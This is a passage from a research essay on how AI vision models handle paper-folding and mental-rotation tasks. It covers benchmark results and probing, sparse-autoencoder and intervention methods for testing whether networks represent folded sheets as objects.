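People answered only items with one or two steps and got 12 of 16 right (75 percent) in each format. On items of that length, o3 scored 17 percent with video, 22 percent with images and 41 percent with text. People showed no sign of doing better without pictures, though 16 answers per format give only a very rough estimate.

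A model can name the unfolding steps correctly and still get the holes wrong. When the video showed a single fold along a vertical crease, o3 always named the right unfolding step and put every hole in the right place. But only 56 percent of its answers were fully correct, because a reflection also changes a shape's direction, and o3 often got the direction wrong.

With more folds, models also added holes that should not have been there. In one example, a diagonal fold came before a horizontal one, and only the horizontal fold put a second layer under the punch. o3's output listed both unfolding steps correctly but reflected the hole too many times. Yilmaz and colleagues found that this kind of layering mistake produced extra holes in about 13 percent of o3's video answers and 17 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's.

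Rotating the folded sheet also made the folding problems harder, even though rotation is a rigid transformation. o3 named the right unfolding step on 100 percent of items with a single vertical fold, but on 38 percent when a rotation followed the fold. A quarter turn makes a vertical crease horizontal, so the model has to track how the crease's orientation changes.

In the reverse task, planning, the model sees the open sheet and proposes folds and up to two punches that would produce it. Several plans can be correct, so Yilmaz and colleagues ran each proposal through their folding simulator. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 10 percent of 400 items and o3 on 9.5 percent.

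### Other tests of changing shapes

The benchmark *Paper Folding Puzzles* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier on five tasks. Each question had four options.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the pattern after unfolding | 72.6% | 41.7% (Doubao 1.6 Flash and GLM-4.1V) |
| Find the step that does not occur | 86.5% | 41.0% (o4-mini) |
| Work out the folds from the pattern | 87.7% | 37.8% (o4-mini) |
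| Fold a flat net into a cube | 82.7% | 30.3% (o4-mini) |
| Unfold a cube into a net | 83.7% | 29.2% (o4-mini) |

Part of this gap comes from the way Zhou and colleagues chose the questions. They removed questions that people found too hard and favoured ones that were easy for people but difficult for current models. The benchmark also has no rotation task, so it can't show whether folding is especially hard for models.

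*Ascending the Infinite Ladder* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has "deformation" in its full title but includes no folding tasks. Models cut, turn, colour and stack flat shapes, and turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A model starts with one-step problems and moves up a level whenever it answers at least three of five questions correctly. Its score is roughly the number of steps it can follow before failing twice at the same level. When predicting the result of a sequence, people reached an average of 31.5 steps with flat shapes and 6.7 with the cube. The best model, o3, reached 27.0 and 4.2. The July 2026 version of the paper still concludes that targeted training does not make models good at the three-dimensional tasks.

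Origami questions can also include physically impossible folds as answer options. *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* (2026) shows a model the front and back of a partly folded origami figure and asks it to choose the next step. The instructions tell it not to pick the most similar picture, because an option with an identical outline may contain an illegal swap of layers, while a correct fold may change the outline greatly. Wrong answers that keep the outline but swap the layers are useful for the matched test, since a network that relied on image features would tend to choose them.

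### Scores from newer models

The rotation questions in *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) show two views of a stack of objects, 90 or 180 degrees apart. The model reports how many objects are visible in one view but not the other. The scores below, from July 2026, are for the 90-degree questions.

| | Writes a number | Chooses among five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 96.5% |
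| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 35.1% | 22.3% |

On the same stacks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points below people in one format and 55 points below in the other. The written version may measure careful counting more than rotation. Its answers may also be fairly easy to guess, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small older model, got 25.7 percent on it but only 2.1 percent when counting all the objects in a stack.

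The revised Purdue rotation test, a standard test for humans, has 30 items. In each, the test-taker sees how one object was turned and picks which of five pictures shows a second object after the same turn. In a large 2011 study, undergraduates averaged 63.6 percent. Monjoree and Yan (2026), in *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, found in October that GPT-5.6 answered four items correctly (13.3 percent), which is below chance. Prompts that broke the problem into steps raised its score to between 40 and 48 percent. Adding labelled x, y and z axes to the pictures as well raised it to between 96 and 100 percent.

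The answers to this test are available online, and GPT-5.6 scored 100 percent when Monjoree and Yan told it to look them up. They told it not to in the main experiments. Memorised answers would not easily explain the effect of the axes, because the questions were the same apart from the axes. The prompt tells the model to check whether each option's axes match the prediction, so a model could probably do most of the task by comparing labels.

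*FoldingAgent* (2026) describes a test from September in which models had to reconstruct origami procedures from videos. Working as plain agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of five sequences and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed one. When the models were given a workflow that stores the paper's geometry in a file and compares a rendering of it with a photo of the target, GPT-5.5 completed four sequences and the other two completed all five. The improvement was large for every model, though the test used only five videos.

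There is less evidence about GPT-6 Astra. In November it scored 72 percent on the rotation questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), against 70 percent for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of about two questions. Those questions concern 20 recorded scenes and may not involve turning an object at all. Monjoree and Yan tried GPT-6 Astra on one sample Purdue question and found its reasoning inaccurate, but one question is too few to judge a model.

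### Solving a punched hole in coordinates

Newer models may well solve all of these tests, but that would not show that they have an object-based visual representation, because a model can turn the picture into numbers and work out the answer in text or code.

An 8 by 8 cm sheet has its lower left corner at (0, 0). The first fold, along the diagonal from that corner, brings the lower right half over the upper left half. The second fold brings the top down along the line $y = 4$. A punch then goes through the paper at (5, 2).

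Once a model has read those facts, it no longer needs the picture. Two rules give the final position of any point on the sheet:

1. If $y < x$, swap the two coordinates.
2. If $y$ is now greater than 4, replace it with $8 - y$.

Reflecting the punch across the second crease gives (5, 6). Reflecting both points across the diagonal gives (2, 5) and (6, 5). The model can now run all four candidates forward through the rules and keep those that end up under the punch.

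| Point on the open sheet | After the first fold | After the second fold | Hole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (2, 5) | (2, 3) | No |
| (5, 6) | (5, 6) | (5, 2) | Yes |
| (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (2, 3) | No |
| (6, 5) | (5, 6) | (5, 2) | Yes |

The open sheet has two holes, at (5, 6) and (6, 5). The flap from the second fold sticks out past the paper beneath it, so the punch passes through only the flap's two layers. A model that reflected the hole at every fold would list four holes, much as o3 did in Yilmaz and colleagues' example.

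This calculation fits in a few lines of code. *Mind's Eye* (2026), another benchmark with both rotation and folding items, generates its folding questions with a program that finds the answers similarly, by unfolding the sheet and mirroring the holes. The pair of folded and cut sheets does not prevent this kind of calculation, since the same rules cover both. Rotation is just as easy to compute. If $y$ is height, a quarter turn about the vertical axis moves a cube from $(x, y, z)$ to $(z, y, -x)$, and a program can try every such turn to see whether two block shapes match.

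These coordinates are arguably an object-based representation, since they track the material by recording that (5, 6) and (6, 5) are different points on the paper that end up in the same place. But the model built that representation in text. For this, its vision encoder only had to supply the positions of some lines and a dot, which are image features.

There is good evidence that models solve these problems by manipulating symbols when they can. Zhang and colleagues read 900 responses from three models and found that the stronger models more often encoded a shape as symbols and then applied the operations one at a time. When they replaced the pictures of flat shapes with text codes, o3's average rose from 27.0 steps to 671.4, while people's fell from 31.5 to 7.2. Following 671 cuts and turns is routine for a program that edits a short string of symbols, though it would be astonishing for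 a person relying on mental imagery.

A model asked for an immediate answer can't write out coordinates first. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27 percent on SpatialViz-Bench when it answered directly and 33 percent when it reasoned in writing first. Several open models did worse with written reasoning, especially on purely visual tasks such as three-dimensional rotation. Even when a model answers directly, researchers can only find out what it computed internally by examining or altering its activity as it answers.

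### Misreading the picture

A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have misread the picture before doing any folding. Yilmaz and colleagues checked for this in a small preliminary test. Claude 4, GPT-4o and o3 all counted the holes in a series of pictures and named their shapes without error. But when asked which of the sheet's 32 triangles each hole was in, they were right only 33, 16 and 25 percent of the time, respectively.

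Yilmaz and colleagues therefore wrote the holes' starting positions into the prompts for the main test. This was sensible, but it means the image and video versions of MentalBlackboard also give part of the problem in text. The models still had to read the folds from the images or video.

Zhou and colleagues found similar mistakes. The best models misjudged the size, shape, direction or number of the cutouts. When working backwards from a finished pattern, they mostly failed at the first fold, misplacing the crease or getting its direction wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors of four models by hand and attributed nearly 60 percent to either perception or spatial transformation. Judging how the models represent objects would require separate figures for those two causes.

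Misreading can even produce a gap between rotation and folding scores in a model that handles both equally well, if the folding items contain more pictures. Suppose a model reads each picture correctly 90 percent of the time and makes no mistakes after that. It would correctly answer $0.9^2 = 81$ percent of rotation items with two pictures, but only $0.9^4 = 66$ percent of folding items with four pictures, one for each stage.

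Misreading does not explain every failure, though. On the Rubik's Cube, text codes that removed the need to read a picture raised o3's average only from 4.2 steps to 4.4. On *Spatial-IQ*'s counting task, Rim and colleagues gave the objects distinct colours to make them easier to tell apart. For three of the models, accuracy rose from about 15 percent to between 21 and 24 percent, still far below the 82 percent people reached without the colours.

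A researcher could separate the two causes by first asking the model where the crease and the hole are, then scoring the folding question only on items where it locates both correctly. The rotation items would need the same filter. This filtering would probably remove the more cluttered pictures, so the researcher would also need to check that the remaining pairs still match.

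## Reading the fold from a network's internal activity

A researcher can bypass the written answer and look for the fold in the numbers a network computes along the way. The procedure is the same for any property of a card:

1. Render pictures of many cards with software that records the property's true value.
2. Run each picture through the network and save the activity at every layer.
3. Train a readout for each layer on some of the cards.
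4. Test it on new cards, materials, creases and fold angles.
5. Repeat the training and testing with inputs or labels that shouldn't work, such as raw pixels.

Activity from every layer of the network is worth saving because the best layer for reading the fold may be in the middle, as it was for rotation. Exact labels are easy to get, since *Learn2Fold* (2026), a system that generates origami, stores a signed angle for every crease, and the file format behind *FoldingAgent* also records which layer of paper lies on top. Deciding which property to read is harder, because some can be read even from networks that may not represent the card as an object.

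### Fold angle

*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) came close to reading a fold angle. Its pictures showed two flat panels meeting at a ridge or valley. If each panel slants 40 degrees away from the picture plane, the fold is 80 degrees. The pictures had no shading or outlines, so only the random dots on the panels revealed the slant.

Zhang and colleagues trained linear readouts on the vision encoders of four vision-language models. At the best layer of each, the readout accounted for 88 to 94 percent of the variation in slant and distinguished ridges from valleys at least 99 percent of the time. The written answers of the models they tested clustered at a few values, such as 0 and 45 degrees, whatever the picture showed, so a test that relied on text would have missed the slant information in the encoders.

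Still, a readable fold angle is weak evidence that a network represents a card. The angle describes a surface at one moment, and a network that represented only rigid shape would encode it too. Image cues also provide much of the information a readout needs. After a single layer of one encoder, a readout recovered 99 percent of the variation in optical slant, which follows directly from how the dots change across the picture. The test was also fairly easy, because each combination of slant, field of view and fold direction appeared with 12 dot patterns, so most test pictures probably had the same geometry as some training picture.

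### Which parts belong to one sheet

If a network represents a folded card as one object, its activity should link the two panels. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained readouts to decide whether two patches of a photograph lay on the same object, in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* Always answering "different" would score 72.6 percent. The best readout scored 90.2 percent on DINOv2-Large, 82.9 on CLIP and 76.3 on the masked autoencoder MAE. Yet Zhang and colleagues could read slant from an MAE about as well as from a vision-language model's encoder. A network can apparently encode how a surface slants while encoding little about which patches belong to the same object.

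A high average on this task may come mostly from patches that are close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the result changes with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the readout gave two patches of the same object a 74 percent probability of belonging together when they were within 3 patches of each other, and 50 percent when they were more than 22 apart. On a second set of photographs, the decline fitted

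$$P(d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ is about 5.5 and $c$ is about 0.43. The floor $c$ seems to reflect the object's category. The readout was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

That is a problem for folded cards, because the wrong answer is another card. But Singal's result suggests a test. Singal measured distance straight across the picture, and a fold can bring two corners together in the picture while they stay far apart along the paper. If a fold moves them from 10 patches apart to 5, the part of the probability that depends on distance should grow by a factor of $e^{5/5.5}$, or about 2.5. If the network instead links the corners because they belong to one sheet, the probability should barely change. Repeating the test with corners of two different cards, placed at the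 same distances, would show how much closeness contributes by itself.

### Hidden marks and motion

Suppose a 12 cm strip has a mark 10 cm from its left edge, and the right half folds over the left. The mark ends up face down, 2 cm from the left edge. As with the folded and cut sheets, the network's input has to show the fold happening. Reading out a position of 2 cm from the network's activity would be evidence that it tracked the paper's movement. If the readout is 10 cm, the network may have stored only the mark's last visible position.

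Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, ran a similar test on V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder turns the visible parts of a video into embeddings and whose predictor estimates the embeddings of the missing parts. In rendered scenes, an opaque box closed over a ball and moved on. For the next 3.5 seconds, a linear readout of the encoder's activity at the box's position could still detect whether the ball was inside, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00. The same readout, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in only 2 percent of scenes half a second after the box closed, and in none after that.

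The encoder's success needs a caveat because it processes all the frames together, so its activity at the box can draw on earlier frames that show the ball. Xie and Alanwar also tested the readout on a coin in a real hand, where it scored 0.75 to 0.89 while the palm was open and 0.56 to 0.59 once it closed. A closing hand is a closer model for a fold than a box is because it changes shape, but real footage is also harder than rendered scenes in other ways.

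Their controls included a box that had never held a ball and a ball that left the picture just as the box closed. These would transfer well to paper folding, where the controls could be a strip with no mark and a strip whose mark disappears before the fold.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) also trained readouts of motion on two video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, a video version of MAE. A ball's speed and the size of its acceleration were readable from the early layers. Its direction became readable about a third of the way through the network. At about the same depth, accuracy at telling physically possible videos from impossible ones rose from chance to between 85 and 95 percent.

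The readouts for direction and for impossibility relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, which suggests that the network doesn't use a single description of motion for both. The same comparison would be useful for cards. Since a fold rotates one panel, a network could encode fold angle and rotation angle in overlapping patterns or in separate ones.

One kind of impossible video showed an object changing shape, such as a cube turning into a cone. A readout trained on such videos might also label a folding card impossible. Testing it on folding objects would show whether it detects violations of physics or any change of shape.

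### Distance along the surface

Surface distance separates the hypotheses best. Suppose two marks lie $a$ and $b$ cm from the crease, on opposite panels, along a line that crosses the crease at a right angle. After a fold of angle $\theta$, the two distances are

$$d_{\text{straight}} = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\theta}, \qquad d_{\text{surface}} = a + b$$

Three pictures are enough to separate them.

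| Card | Straight-line distance | Surface distance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, marks 4 cm either side of the crease | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| The same card folded by 120° | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Flat, marks 2 cm either side of the crease | 4 cm | 4 cm |

A rigid-shape representation provides the straight-line distance, so a readout from it should give the second and third cards the same value. An object-based representation also provides the distance along the material, which should let a readout give the first and second cards the same value.

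A full record of the folded card's shape implies the surface distance, just as a plaster cast of the card would let anyone measure that distance with a tape. A powerful readout could therefore calculate the distance from the shape, and its success would reflect its own calculation rather than the network's.

One solution is to train the readout only on flat cards, then test it on the card folded by 120 degrees. On a flat card, the straight-line distance between the marks equals the distance along the material, so the labels fit both. The flat cards should appear at many angles in depth, or the readout may learn the distance between the marks in the picture. On the folded card, a value near 4 cm would suggest that the readout has picked up straight-line distance, and a value near 8 cm that the network already represents distance along the material. A value near neither would probably mean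 that the readout doesn't work on folded cards.

The marks have to vary from picture to picture, independently of the fold, so that the readout can't learn one value per card. The cards can't have printed grids, because eight 1 cm squares between the marks would show that they are 8 cm apart along the card, whatever the fold. Evenly spaced dots give a rougher version of the same clue, so the scale of any texture should vary too.

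Panels of equal width create another shortcut. If each mark is four fifths of the way from the crease to the outer edge of its panel, those fractions give the surface distance between the marks without any information about depth. Unequal panels make this harder. A photograph doesn't fix absolute size, so the labels should be fractions of the card's full width, such as 0.8 for marks 8 cm apart along the surface of a 10 cm card.

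The labels can be wrong when the card is closed. *SelfGeo* (2024), which finds matching points on deformable shapes, describes how a path computed over a point cloud can jump between parts of a surface that touch. Measuring distances on the unfolded pattern avoids this. *GEKey* (2026) notes that surface distances on bodies and clothing stay roughly the same through most changes of pose, so similar labels could work for cloth.

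A network that represents two panels and a hinge could also compute the surface distance between the marks by adding their distances from the crease. A sheet that bends without a crease would therefore be a better test of whether the network tracks the material.

### Choosing a readout

| Readout | What success shows | What failure may mean instead |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between embeddings | The network separates the cases without training on the task | Other information outweighs the quantity |
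| Linear | A weighted sum of the activity recovers the quantity | The network stores it in another form |
| Small network | The activity contains enough to work the quantity out | The readout had too few training pictures |

Similarity is the strictest readout, but it can miss much of the information in a network's activity. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) used DINOv2's activity to compare ways of ranking image pairs by how much their depth differed. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the correct order, while a learned measure reached 0.78.

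Linear readouts can fail to detect whether two patches are on the same card. Suppose one number in the activity is +1 for patches on card A and −1 for patches on card B. Two patches on A add up to 2, two on B to −2, and one on each to 0, so no single cut-off separates the matching pairs from the mixed pair. Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, because it gives +1 for both matching pairs and −1 for the mixed pair. Li and colleagues found that readouts that multiply in this way beat linear ones from the middle layers onward. Multiplying readouts are still a fair test of what information is easily available to these networks, because the networks also compare patches by multiplication.

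A network may also encode the same quantity along different directions, depending on its value. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a robot-control model encodes distance from a target along different directions for near and far targets. Surface distance might likewise need separate readouts for short and long distances.

### Safeguards

A readout's score is meaningful only when compared with the score it gets from inputs that contain no object representation. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) trained the same kind of readout on six simple measurements of each patch (its row, its column, three colour values and edge strength) and subtracted that score from VGGT's. For cards, the baseline inputs would be raw pixels and the marks' positions in the picture.

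The same network with random weights is a harder baseline to beat, because even random layers combine pixels in ways that a readout can use. This baseline may still be too easy. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes a network trained to predict fluid flow that beat its untrained version on three quantities. But two control networks that had never been given real physics data did as well or better on fluid quantities. The equivalent control for cards would be a network trained only on rigid objects.

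Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the readout on arbitrary labels. In a version for cards, each card would get a random "distance" that stayed the same in all its pictures, so the readout could learn it only by memorising cards. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the arbitrary one. A readout that scores 90 percent on the real task and 85 percent on the arbitrary one has a selectivity of 5 points, so it deserves less trust than one that scores 88 and 55 percent, which has a selectivity of 33 points.

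For continuous quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels ten times and reports the share of the control error that the real readout removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}$$

But arbitrary labels can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), they made one method look the least selective of those compared, while other tests suggested the opposite. Arbitrary labels should therefore be used alongside the untrained network, not in place of it.

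The test cards should also include new combinations of familiar properties. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that when a network packs more factors into its activity than it has dimensions, a linear readout can work on the combinations in its training data and fail on others. For example, a readout trained on grey cards folded by 30 degrees and blue cards folded by 90 degrees might fail on grey cards folded by 90 degrees.

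### A readout that fails on new folds

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a small network to read the surface distance between two marks on a card with a central vertical crease, folded by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. The marks are equally far from the crease and 2 to 10 cm apart along the paper. With shuffled labels, the average error is 2.0 cm, the same as always answering 6 cm would give.

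| Test pictures | Trained network | Untrained network | Raw pixels | Error removed, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cards, familiar folds | 0.4 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.4 cm | 80% |
| New materials, familiar folds | 0.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.8 cm | 75% |
| New angle (120°) | 1.8 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm | 10% |
| New crease (diagonal) | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 5% |

The last two rows make it hard to argue that the network represents distance along the paper. The first two rows alone would suggest that it does, since it easily beats both baselines and the result holds on new materials.

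The readout may have learned to multiply the straight-line distance by a fixed factor for each training angle. For these marks the correct factor is $1/\cos(\theta/2)$, which is 1.41 at 90 degrees and 2 at 120. Marks 6 cm apart along the paper are 3 cm apart in a straight line after a 120-degree fold. Using the factor for 90 degrees gives 4.2 cm, 1.8 cm too short. If this explanation is right, nearly all the errors at 120 degrees should be underestimates of about 29 percent.

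The steeper fold may also hide too much of the card. The researcher could train a new readout on 120-degree folds and test it on new cards. If it succeeded, the activity would contain the information, but in a form that changes with the angle.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these readouts test for a property the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's activity into a large set of simpler features. It learns by reconstructing the activity from the few features that are active at once. Ideally, one feature would correspond to a crease or a fold.

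In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to V-JEPA 2, using 5,000 first-person clips, half of which showed an object changing in size, shape, composition or texture. Linear readouts detected the change with a score of 0.751 from the autoencoder's features and 0.702 from the original activity, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison is a little uneven, because the readout from the features had 16 times as many inputs and a different training procedure.

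Five of the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment of change had a recognisable pattern. The clearest was active when a hand moved an object or shifted its grip on it. Some of the readable signal may therefore reflect the hands that usually accompany such changes rather than the object's new shape.

Fold angle is particularly hard to read because it is continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found, mainly in language models, that sparse autoencoders tend to spread a continuous quantity over many features, each active over part of the range. One feature might respond to folds of 20 to 40 degrees and another to folds of 35 to 60, and neither would look like fold angle by itself.

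In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group features into blocks to avoid this. On artificial data, their method recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variation in each hidden factor, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In DINOv3, they found blocks that follow lighting and shadow, so a block that seemed to follow the fold might actually be following the shadow at the crease. Tests with flat cards that have a printed brightness step would help to distinguish the two.

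A good reconstruction does not mean that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three explained about 67 percent of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, the type Tjitrahardja used, recovered 99.9 percent, but only 43 percent in a more realistic setting. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues found that, for vision encoders, the usual measures of feature interpretability do not agree with one another or with a score that the team had checked against human judgments.

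Rendered cards would be a more direct check, since the software supplies the true fold angle. A researcher could take any feature that seems to respond to folding and test whether its activity still follows the angle with new materials, creases and lighting.

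## Testing whether the network uses what was read

A readout can recover a fold angle even if no later layer uses that angle. Folding a card changes its shading, outline and hidden area, so a network's activity may contain several records that change together. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that when several descriptions of the world can be read from the same activity, a readout can't show which one the network uses.

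*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* includes a case of information that was readable but apparently unused. Emu3, a model that handles text and images, received written directions for a walk and had to answer yes or no to whether the walk ended where it began. A readout of its activity predicted whether the walk ended unusually far from the start with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet Emu3 answered only 12 to 18 percent of the questions correctly. A score that low on yes-or-no questions probably means that many outputs contained no usable answer.

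A network can also rely on a direction (a fixed weighted combination of a layer's numbers) that is poor for reading information. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing one direction badly damaged spatial answers. Yet using that direction to distinguish a spatial task from a logic task gave only 54 percent accuracy, compared with 82.5 percent for an average random direction. The direction that is best for reading information may therefore be the wrong one to change.

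### Exchanging the fold between two sheets

To find out whether a network uses the fold, a researcher can change the activity that seems to record it and see what happens to the answer. The folded and cut sheets suit this test because they look identical at the end, but the folded sheet opens to show four holes and the cut sheet has one. Suppose a network has seen both histories and gives the right number each time, and a readout has located the fold in a few directions at one layer. The test then has five steps:

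1. Run the network on both sheets and save the activity at that layer.
2. Run the folded sheet again, but replace its activity along the fold directions with the values saved from the cut sheet.
3. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the answer changes from four holes to one.
4. Make the opposite exchange, and check whether the answer changes from one hole to four.
5. Repeat the exchanges with questions that the fold doesn't affect, such as the colour of the paper. Those answers should stay the same.

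If $h_F$ and $h_C$ are the activity for the folded and cut sheets, the altered activity in step 2 is

$$h' = h_F + BB^{\top}(h_C - h_F)$$

where the columns of $B$ are the fold directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1. Multiplying by $BB^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines its score as the share of examples in which the network's altered output matches the hypothesis's prediction. If 80 of 100 exchanges produce the predicted number of holes, the score is 80 percent.

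The opposite exchange matters because a damaged network might default to a small number such as one. A sheet folded only along $x = 4$ gives an even sharper test. Copying its fold into the twice-folded sheet should give two holes, at (1, 3) and (7, 3), and a damaged network is unlikely to produce exactly that answer.

A null result can also mislead, because later layers may recover the original fold from patches the researcher did not exchange. The exchange therefore has to cover every patch of every picture.

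Random changes of equal size show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. In a layer with 1,000 numbers, a random direction typically captures only about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3 percent, of the length of the difference between the two sheets. Exchanging activity along it would change almost nothing, so the researcher must scale the random change up to the length of the real one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* reports such a comparison for another model, Chameleon-7B. Removing the chosen direction lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 15.2 points more than on a logic task. Random removals of matching size lowered accuracy on the navigation task by an average of 1.9 points less than on the logic task.

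The researcher should also choose the layer, the directions and the size of the change using one set of cards, then run the final test on another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for the parts of a network thought to perform a task change with seemingly trivial choices about how to remove activity.

### Removing one direction from Qwen3-VL

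*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* applies an intervention to its text-only rotation and folding questions. The direction $v$ comes from subtracting a model's average activity on image input from its average activity on text. The intervention removes whatever part of the activity $h$ lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - (h^{\top}v)\,v$$

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B on 100 easy questions of each kind, where guessing would give 25 percent.

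| | Correct, before and after | Answers completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | 89% → 50% | 89% → 50% |
| Rotation | 78% → 23% | 77% → 40% |
| Perspective taking | 54% → 32% | about 100% → 99% |

After the removal, the model's score for correct folding answers fell by 39 points, or almost half. The number of correct answers equals the number of completed ones both before and after. If both columns cover the same questions, as the match suggests, every completed answer was right, and the whole drop comes from answers the model didn't finish. Some of those might have turned out wrong, but the scores don't show that the model folded less accurately.

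On rotation, by contrast, the model completed 37 fewer answers after the removal, and about 17 of the 40 it did complete were wrong, compared with almost none before. (The study reports one more correct answer than completed answers at the start, so the two must be counted slightly differently.) Perspective taking, which asks how a scene looks from another position, is the clearest case because the model kept answering but made more mistakes.

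A repeat of the folding test could allow longer answers, or skip the written reasoning and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. It should also include random directions, which the study tested on rotation and perspective taking but not on folding. Five random directions lowered rotation accuracy by 7 points on average, while the real direction lowered it by 55. The random directions changed perspective-taking accuracy by at most 4 points.

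The removal affected more than spatial answers. When the 32B model had to recall colours and materials from a written description, its accuracy fell from 100 to 29 percent, whereas removing three random directions left it at 100. Its accuracy on a logic task fell only from 58 to 56 percent, so the model had not simply stopped working.

The effect was narrower in the 8B model, where accuracy on folding problems fell from 79 to 31 percent and colour recall only from 100 to 96. But that model's accuracy at tracking objects through 12 repaintings also fell, from 96 to 44 percent. The direction seems to matter for several kinds of scene-description problem, and nothing in how it was constructed ties it to folds. Swapping the record of one particular fold would be a much more specific test.

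### Othello and the edited board

The best-known interventions of this kind were made on networks trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps, so the legal moves depend on every earlier flip. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being given the rules or pictures of the board.

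A readout could recover the board from the network's activity. The experimenters adjusted that activity until the readout gave a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, recounts that the predictions followed the edited board. The logic is the same as in the change from four holes to one, since a specific edit leads to a specific new answer.

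The textbook also notes that the readout was itself a small neural network, so it might have computed the board state from simpler information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) addressed this weakness by labelling each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear readout could then recover the board state, and adding a single vector to the activity at each layer changed the predicted moves.

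*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear readout got 98.6 percent of squares right with the labels "mine" and "yours", but only 74.5 percent with black and white. The lower score is worse than that of a baseline that records where players put their discs and ignores all the flips. A fold might likewise be hard to read relative to the camera but easy to read relative to the paper, so a researcher should try both before concluding that the network doesn't represent it.

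Later work questioned whether such networks represent the board completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared a network trained on artificial games with one trained on championship games. The championship network mostly failed to treat different openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. It also broke down immediately when the experimenters forced it away from its preferred moves, while the network trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly.

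### What the network learns next

Vafa and colleagues test a network by training it further. They make up many small tasks in which the right output depends only on the state of the world, such as a random 0 or 1 for each Othello board. After training on a few examples, the network gives outputs for new move lists. Two scores summarise the results:

- Respecting state is the probability that two move lists leading to the same board get the same output.
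- Distinguishing state is the probability that two move lists leading to different boards get different outputs.

A network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to base its outputs on the board.

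Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the true board. The networks had apparently recovered little more of the board than they needed to find the next legal move.

In their other main example, a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, accounting for over 99.99 percent of the variation. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. They found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found Newton's law every time for a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

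These results don't contradict the board edits. Further training changes a network, so a low score doesn't settle what the network was using before. An edit to one square could also produce the right moves in a network that represents only part of the board.

The same could happen with paper. After an exchange, a network might answer "four holes" because the activity records four layers under the punch but not where the rest of the sheet went. The researcher should therefore ask several questions that depend on the fold. When the cut sheet receives the folded sheet's activity, the number of holes should rise from one to four and the area of the opened paper from 16 to 64 square centimetres. If only the number of holes changes, the directions probably hold only a count of layers.

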